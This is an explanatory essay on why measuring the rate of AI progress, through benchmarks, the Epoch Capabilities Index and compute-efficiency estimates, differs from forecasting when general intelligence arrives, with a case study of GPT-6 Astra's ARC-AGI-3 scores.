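# Measuring the rate of AI progress separately from the arrival of general intelligence

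## What separates a rate of progress from the arrival of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a paper on military technology. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Many of the largest AI organizations now aim to build AGI within the coming decade, and much public argument about AI concerns when it will appear.

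The rate of AI progress is the gain in measured capability per unit of time, and researchers estimate it from tests that AI systems have already taken. Estimating when general intelligence will arrive requires different information. Someone can have a good answer to one question without having any answer to the other, though people tend to ask both at once.

### Level, rate, acceleration, threshold

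A car crossing a plain towards a mountain range illustrates the difference. Its position on the road is a level, and its speed is a rate. The car accelerates if its speed climbs from 60 to 90 kilometres an hour, but not while it holds steady at 90, even though it is going fast. A threshold is a fixed point on the road, and arrival is the moment when the car first passes it. Two passengers can agree on the car's speed throughout the trip and still disagree about when they will reach the mountains, because one means the first foothills and the other means the pass.

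For AI, the level is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date, so it never falls. The rate of progress is how fast the frontier rises, either on one benchmark or on an index that combines many, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Even on a single test, ten points may be easy to gain at the bottom of the scale and very hard to gain at the top. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by 2.5 and algorithms improve by 3, which multiplies to 11.25, and they round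 down. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has the same height, and a steepening curve on an ordinary scale. It also doesn't determine how fast capability grows. Ability rises in equal yearly steps if every further gain takes another tenfold increase in effective compute, but it grows about tenfold a year if it is proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can say definitively which pattern will hold.

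Measuring a rate requires a scale and two dates. Measuring acceleration requires at least three dates, because it compares the rate in one period with the rate in another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported such a comparison in November 2026 after spending about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scale was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

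A measure of how much AI progress has sped up depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the baseline for METR's overall estimate as March 2024 to October 2025, while a METR statement in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* compares the past year with the two years from October 2023. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later progress look like a larger acceleration. These questions about the baseline can be debated without defining AGI.

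Arrival is the reverse. It needs a definition of the finish and a way to check whether a system meets it, and it needs no index. The forecasting site Metaculus has run two AGI questions on this pattern, which Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* sets out in full. The easier one is a checklist of four items:

- pass a Turing test (hold a typed conversation that judges take for a human's) at the level of a particular prize;
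- score 90% on a set of sentence puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder checklist includes passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning and assembling a model Ferrari. A judge could settle either question by checking whether the listed criteria had been met, without knowing how fast the field was moving. The choice of criteria makes a large difference to the forecast date. In June 2022, the site's forecasters expected the two checklists to be completed nearly ten years apart.

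### What counts as general intelligence

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and remarked that 100 experts would probably give 100 related but different ones. Most definitions that matter for forecasts use one of three criteria: whether a system matches people across their mental abilities, can do their jobs, or has changed the economy.

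*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, which it derives from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability contributes 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

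That percentage measures a level of ability, and the rate of progress is how fast it rises. OpenAI released the two models a little under two and a half years apart, so the score rose by roughly 12 points a year. The scores for the separate abilities show why this rate is a poor basis for forecasting AGI. Dividing the missing 43 points by 12 puts AGI three and a half years after GPT-5, but 23 of those points are in three abilities that had not improved between the two models: storing new long-term memories (0% for both), retrieving memories (4%) and speed (3%). Mathematics was already at its full 10%, so it could not raise the total any further. Both models are old by now and a new grading might give quite different results, but the problem with the forecast does not depend on these particular numbers.

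Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero on long-term memory storage and be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the sum. They also concede that other weights would be reasonable. Different weights would change a model's overall score and the slope of the trend, but a score of 100% would still require a perfect score on every ability, as long as the weighting counts them all.

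Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which Morris and colleagues proposed, deliberately sets several thresholds, grading systems by performance and generality. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at "Emerging", one level below "Competent", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), note that by this framework systems of about 2024 had not passed that level. The framework does not settle which level counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent" best fits many earlier definitions, but they match OpenAI's definition to "Virtuoso", two levels higher.

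According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as either narrow or general, and they propose five grades of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that no institution has a set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. These gaps matter more for dating the arrival of general intelligence than for measuring progress, because a researcher can track a percentile from year to year without deciding which percentile marks the arrival.

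Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed testing systems on ten mental faculties and reporting, for each, the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would do at least as well as almost everyone. Either level could define the arrival of general intelligence, though they are far apart. "Human level" also depends on which people a system is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

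Some definitions of AGI are based on how well a system can do people's jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, uses a similar definition and lists related ones. One requires systems that could do most human jobs at least as well as the typical person does them. Another requires systems that match the best human professionals in virtually all cognitive tasks.

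Such definitions are appealing because work is observable and people already pay for it. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear market value, and that a definition based on economic value seems to require that somebody put the system to work. A system might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, and Morris and colleagues would count the ability alone. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

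Some definitions set the threshold by AI's effect on the economy. The usual term is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often define this more concretely as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. That threshold is itself a rate, but of economic growth rather than AI capability. A cruder test, which OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, is whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, which seems a fair objection.

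Economic definitions also add a delay between a capability and its measured effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and society begins to change measurably. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may well spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring factories and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right, and they can agree about how fast models are improving.

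There may also be no single moment when AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI as a point on a continuum and suggest that a series of large changes across many areas of science and technology may be a better picture than a single step. Morris and colleagues also prefer to describe a path rather than an endpoint, but they think that reaching "Competent AGI" may set off rapid social change. If Genewein and colleagues are right, the arrival date deserves less attention than it gets.

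### Distance and speed

Suppose that the best model stands at 170 on some capability index, and that people with different definitions place the AGI threshold anywhere from 200 to 320. The numbers are invented. At a constant rate, the time left is the distance divided by the speed:

years to arrival = (threshold − current level) ÷ points gained per year

| Rate of progress | Threshold at 200 (30 points away) | Threshold at 320 (150 points away) |
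|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 30 points a year | 1 year | 5 years |

Doubling the rate of progress halves the time to reach each threshold. It also halves the gap between the early and late dates, from eight years to four, which helps anyone making plans. But the late date is still five times as far off as the early one, as it would be at any constant rate, because the late threshold is 150 and the early one is 30. Someone who learns that the rate has doubled should bring all their dates forward, but will know no more about which threshold is right.

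Continued acceleration works somewhat differently from a single jump in speed. If the rate starts at 15 points a year and rises by 5 points a year each year, the model reaches 200 in about 1.6 years and 320 in about 5.3. The far threshold moves forward by more because the model has longer to pick up speed, and the ratio between the two times drops from five to a little over three. However, this takes years of sustained acceleration, and one measured doubling does not establish that more will follow.

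Waiting does not help much either. After a year of progress at 15 points per year, the model scores 185, and the two thresholds are one year and nine years away. Once it passes 200, those who put the threshold there will say that AGI has arrived, while everyone else will still be waiting for it, even though they all agree on the scores.

Even this assumes that AGI corresponds to some score on the index, which may not be true. If the index doesn't test long-term memory, a model could score above 320 and still not meet the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

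## Why are rapid gains taken for the approach of general intelligence?

In late 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "if you just eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", AI looks set to match people by 2026 or 2027. He thought a mild delay was most likely, but he saw fewer and fewer compelling reasons to rule it out in the next few years. Steve Newman, a software engineer, quotes Amodei in *AI is Racing Forward*, a post on his blog Second Thoughts. Newman agrees that progress is fast but denies that AGI is near.

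### What the inference needs

Rapid gains in capability show that AGI is near only if three other conditions hold. The scale used to measure the gains must cover everything AGI requires, or a model could reach the top of the scale without being AGI. The trend must continue until some model crosses the AGI threshold. And the distance to that threshold must be known, because the rate of progress alone isn't enough to estimate when a model will reach it.

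Amodei takes all of this for granted in his remark, but people who expect AGI by about 2030 can make a fuller case, starting with the causes of the trend. Developers train larger models on more computing power. They teach models to reason by rewarding correct answers, let them work longer on each problem, and add software that lets them use tools and carry out many steps. All of these have room to grow for some years, so capabilities should keep rising too. Extending the benchmark trends to about 2028 gives models that reason better than nearly anyone, have expert knowledge of every field and finish projects of several weeks on their own. On this view, whether such a model counts as AGI hardly matters, because it might speed up AI research and so bring further gains.

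This is a much better argument for expecting the trend to last, because it gives both a reason and an approximate time when that reason would stop applying. Around 2030, money and electricity would become hard to find on the necessary scale, and progress would slow. The argument therefore also implies that AGI could take a good deal longer if it has not arrived by then.

The fuller case is weaker on the premise that benchmarks cover what AGI requires. Its careful advocates concede that models might become superhuman at clearly defined tasks and stay poor at long, messy work that depends on a lot of context. Nobody can grade such work quickly, so developers can't easily train models on it. If most knowledge jobs consist largely of such work, benchmark scores could keep rising rapidly for years without any system being able to do those jobs. For the distance to AGI, the case relies on a fairly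 modest threshold, roughly matching people at most knowledge work.

An extrapolation can also come true in some places but not others. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write as much as 90% of all software code in six to nine months. That was largely right for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), but in most other businesses AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in January 2026.

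### Why people skip the premises

Rapid gains are taken for the approach of general intelligence partly because of the names researchers give their tests. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 criticism of "wishful mnemonics", such as naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND, which assumes what the programmer still has to show. McDermott suggested calling the code G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best models outscored people on it and on similar tests, and journalists wrote that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of the skills in their names, and models could often use statistical shortcuts to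 get the right answers.

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, has artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its name. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* described the foundation's mission as "a North Star towards AGI" and promised "enduring AGI benchmarks". A casual reader could easily conclude that a model with a perfect score has reached AGI.

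Another mistake, much older than these tests, is what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticised in the 1960s as the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards landing on the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Hubert Dreyfus (2012) adds that first-step thinking assumes a successful last step. Mitchell notes that people later described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards real intelligence.

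History gives this complaint some support. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But showing that rapid gains don't imply AGI is near gives no reason to think it is far away. Dreyfus needed the further claim that common sense was an obstacle existing methods could not overcome. Language models have become much better at everyday reasoning since Mitchell repeated that claim in 2021, so the obstacle now looks smaller.

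Critics of near-term forecasts often bring up AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its rating climbed extremely fast between 2015 and 2017, and its successor AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi as well. The rapid progress was real, but the ratings measured only skill at board games. Anyone who took them as a sign that AGI was approaching would have expected it within a few years.

A subtler mistake is to treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, as a sign that AGI is close. News such as OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, can encourage this mistake. A system could do a large share of AI research and still be very bad at most other jobs, because AI research takes place on computers, researchers can check many of its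 results quickly, and the people building the tools know this work better than any other. Such a system would raise the rate of progress without meeting a definition of AGI based on matching people across most cognitive work.

Newman sets a higher bar for AI systems leading their own development, which he thinks would require creativity, insight and broadly coherent competence. In 2024 he judged that several breakthroughs by humans were still needed. If he is right, an AI system that ran the whole research process would be good evidence of something close to AGI, but one that only helped with parts of it would not.

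AI companies also stand to gain from talk of AGI. They need a great deal of money, and claims about AGI's arrival attract customers and investors in a way that claims about percentage-point gains do not. Gizmodo remarks that hype at the release of a new model has become common practice.

AI executives' spending may be a better guide than their forecasts to how far they trust a trend. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and from about $10 billion that would give $1 trillion two years later. Yet Amodei said he could not buy computing power on that assumption, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Fivefold annual growth would bring in only $250 billion, and he expected a mistake of this size to bankrupt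 the company. He was treating the continuation of a trend as a risky bet, and predicting the date of AGI from the rate of AI progress is the same kind of bet. He could still be sincere about AGI, since someone can think an outcome likely and still refuse to stake a company on its date.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority noted that the company did not officially call the model AGI, and the Australian Computer Society reported that AI experts questioned Brockman's claim.

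ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC Prize series, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public who had no special experience with puzzles, and people can solve all of the games. The test also counts how many actions a player needs and compares this number with the median among people who completed the same level.

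OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, both published on launch day. They come from different harnesses, meaning the software around a model that controls what it can see and remember. The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and required Astra to decide which notes to carry forward through a game. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which used features designed by OpenAI to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness and 35.2% with the Standard harness.

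OpenAI's announcement compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed two tests. TNW had also printed that comparison. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra. It had good reason to know how much they mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about the same kind of change to Sol. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

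That is still an enormous gain, and it is hard to dismiss as evidence of rapid progress. About six months earlier, frontier models were scoring around 1%. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and acknowledges that it wrongly expected AI models to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels.

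The result is much weaker evidence that general intelligence has arrived, and ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard in response to the result.

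Results with other harnesses also suggest that a near-perfect score does not mean AGI, because better software around a model can produce one without any change to the model itself. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, report a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model that scores about 30% on ARC Prize's own test. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

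Some observers concluded anyway that general intelligence had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls the ARC-AGI tests the "Mount Everest of AI benchmarks" and puts Astra just over the threshold on two of Forrester's three criteria for AGI. Forrester at least states criteria that others can dispute. A score of 99.9% on a test with "AGI" in its name can lead people to declare AGI without stating any.

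### How far there is to go

Newman suggests that AI can be moving fast and still be far from general intelligence, like a speedboat crossing the Pacific Ocean. People tend to picture it either as a speedboat crossing a lake, and so nearly there, or as a rowboat with a long way to go. His examples of tasks that nobody could yet hand to an AI in late 2024 were managing a room of third-graders, writing a tightly plotted novel and troubleshooting an underperforming team. Researchers mostly leave such tasks out of their tests because they prefer tasks that come with all the necessary information and have clear right answers, which are also the easiest to train a model on.

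He also imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played in a team, and that it follows preprogrammed plans and cannot react.

In an earlier Second Thoughts post, *The AI Progress Paradox*, Newman argues that the distance to general intelligence seems to grow as AI improves. Developers of self-driving cars could not discover that emergency vehicles were a problem until their cars could stay in a lane and cope with debris on the road. By then the cars had driven millions of miles without anyone at the wheel, and one of them still drove into wet concrete. He thinks that, for the same reason, every solved task shows researchers more of what general intelligence involves, and that estimates of the remaining time tend to be too optimistic.

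One reader reasonably objected that several of Newman's tasks test access to information more than intelligence, and that a model with a team's emails and messages might troubleshoot the team quite well. Some of his examples may also be out of date, since he wrote before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. The argument about hidden obstacles would sound just as plausible a month before AGI as fifty years before. It is a good reason to be unsure how far away AGI is, but it does not by itself support Newman's estimate, in the earlier post, that the wait would last decades.

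The best answer to both AlphaGo and Newman is the breadth of recent progress. AlphaGo could play only Go, whereas today's leading models each do mathematics, write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, and they have improved at all of these within a few years. When the same methods raise scores on dozens of very different tests, they are more likely to work on a new task. A large set of benchmarks can therefore support the premise that the scale covers what AGI requires, which a rating in a single game could not.

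Success on many benchmarks is stronger evidence of general intelligence when the benchmarks differ more from one another. Newman compares a string of benchmark victories to a tennis player's wins at the French Open, Wimbledon and the US Open, which are impressive but little help in predicting how she would do in the Tour de France. The tasks he had in mind needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace and no long process of revision. Some benchmarks now involve considerably longer work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that Astra spends roughly 40 minutes on each task. Workplace knowledge is harder to test, because a benchmark has to give every model the same starting point and cannot easily reproduce what an employee learns in five years at a company.

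Progress can also be broad but very uneven. The table compares Astra with Sol. The ARC-AGI-3 results use the Standard harness, and all other figures come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8 | 62.7 | 54.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
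| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 94.6 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |

Points on different tests are not equivalent, and GPQA Diamond had little room left for improvement. LifeSciBench had plenty, but Astra barely raised the score. The combined index was almost flat too, though Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version with a harder one, and other indexes may weight Astra's gains differently. Still, anyone who argues from breadth that AGI is near should consider results like these together, because the 99.9% alone, like AlphaGo's success at Go, doesn't show breadth.

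### When progress looks like a standstill

The same inference also misleads people in the other direction. AI can improve quickly while still being far from AGI, but to someone who assumes that rapid progress means AGI is close, the continued absence of AGI can seem to show that progress is slow. In late 2024, some critics argued that AI had plateaued after GPT-4, and pointed to models that miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Newman, who thought AGI was a long way off, rejected this claim as firmly as he rejected Amodei's conclusion.

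A year later, much of the public debate was again about whether AI was slowing down, as Shakeel Hashim describes in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). By METR's measure, the length of software task that the best tested model could complete half the time had risen from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes over the previous twelve months. Most people had no occasion to notice. OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because the existing ones could already suggest a film or name the oldest president. The improvement was most visible in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers used. Some people who did use them were declaring that Anthropic's Claude Code already met a definition of AGI, a claim Hashim considered overstated.

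Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, every step has to succeed, and the steps fail independently. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such jobs. A model that is right 90% of the time completes 12%, and one that is right 99% of the time completes 82%. Someone who tries only whole jobs would see little change between the first model and the second, and might well conclude that AI had stalled, although the error rate on each step had halved. The third model would then look like a sudden breakthrough.

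## How can benchmark scores be turned into a rate?

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a short time. The table shows how four OpenAI models scored on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American mathematics competition. The figures come from an early edition of the ECI, the combined index published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends.

| Model | Release | OTIS Mock AIME score | ECI |
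|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | 125.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 7% | 127.6 |
| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 73% | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | 87% | 150.0 |

By the scores alone, progress was almost zero for 13 months, sped up sharply over the next eight and then slowed by nearly four-fifths. Some of the jump was real, because o1 was among the first models to reason at length before answering. But o1 solved 73% of the problems, so no later model could gain more than 27 points. On the index, GPT-5's gain is only about 30% smaller than o1's.

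Benchmarks also fail to show progress when scores are near zero. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, both scored 1% on the harder test, although the index puts Llama 3-8B nine points lower. An easier test can separate weak models, but GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so that test could show little further improvement. Measuring a rate over several years therefore requires putting easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

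### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study. Their method gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, links them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

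A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 per point:

| Capability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Each step in capability is 10 points, but the steps in score are 10, 38, 38 and 10. If the frontier rose by 10 points of capability every year, the yearly gain in score would almost quadruple and later fall back to 10.

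The same curve can also convert a score into a capability, which makes it possible to link two benchmarks. Suppose that two models with capabilities of 150 and 155 also take a new, harder test and score 12% and 27%. The only such curve that fits both results has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 160. A later model that scores 73% on the harder test must then have a capability of 165. It doesn't need to take the easier test, where it would score over 99%, almost the same as a model at 160.

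Nobody knows the models' capabilities in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer started with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark, then adjusted all the numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale, so they left out any model with results on three or fewer.

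The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

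The rate of progress is then the slope of a line through the capability estimates of models that were the best available when they came out. The slope was 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a year's progress was about as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method estimates capabilities without using release dates or computing power, so any steady rise over time is not built into the estimates.

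Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but it works fairly well because models that are good at one test tend to be good at others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain about 81% of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models, however, do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and some of them do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

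### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies this method to benchmark results. Its early edition used 39 benchmarks and 147 models, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. One of the added benchmarks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, so the ECI and the time horizon are no longer entirely independent evidence.

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points, and its rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 points a year. The scale has no maximum and its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

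Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI corrects scores for guessing and for faulty questions. Random answers earn 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch counts 25% as 0. When the share of faulty questions is known, it counts the best achievable score as 100%. Correcting for faulty questions matters a good deal for the first version of FrontierMath, because 43% of the problems in its first three tiers had errors.

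Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much slopes vary. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI test both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML stays useful for longer.

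The index now comes with error ranges from a Bayesian model, which finds the combinations of capability, difficulty and slope that are plausible given the scores. Each model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range because Epoch AI sets their scores at fixed values. Every other model's range describes its position relative to those two.

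Past scores can change when Epoch AI refits the index, even if nobody has retested the old models. A new model's results may show that a benchmark is harder than it seemed, which raises the estimate for every model that did well on it. In the Rosetta Stone paper, for example, when Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62, narrowing the gap between them by about 6%. The yearly rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units because the longer period included slower years. Anyone comparing an old rate with a new one should take both from the same edition of the index and state the period.

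A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. In the early edition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 when it answered directly and 142.5 when allowed to reason at length, a difference equal to about four months of progress at 13 points a year. Epoch AI now takes the best result on each benchmark from any setting, so the ECI tracks what models can do at their most expensive and doesn't account for the cost of running them.

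### A rate in units of computation

Researchers can also measure progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. Better training methods and better data both reduce the computation needed. Computation is counted in arithmetic operations, so a sixfold fall has a definite meaning, unlike a gain of 13 benchmark points a year.

To estimate the fall, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability depends on the computation used in training and on the quality of the methods:

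capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more computation with the same methods, and b rises as the methods improve. The estimate of k comes from LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, three families of Meta models. The four models in each family shared a training recipe but used different amounts of computation, so comparing models within a family isolates the effect of computation. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units of capability.

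Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so better methods would raise capability by that much each year even if training runs stopped growing. A developer with next year's methods could reach the same capability with ln(computation) lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the computation needed falls roughly sixfold a year.

The trouble is that k sits inside an exponent, so small errors in it become large. If b rises by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.22 gives a yearly fall of 3.9 times and a k of 0.12 gives 11.9 times. The three families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20, and with the uncertainty in b this left a range of 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues also tried several other methods:

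| Method | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|
| k from all models with known computation | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
| k from the three Meta families, frontier models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Same k, models with the best methods for their date | 9 times (range 3 to 40) |
| Directly comparing models of similar capability | 10 times (median; range 2 to 400) |
| One regression on computation and release date | 20 times (range 7 to 40) |

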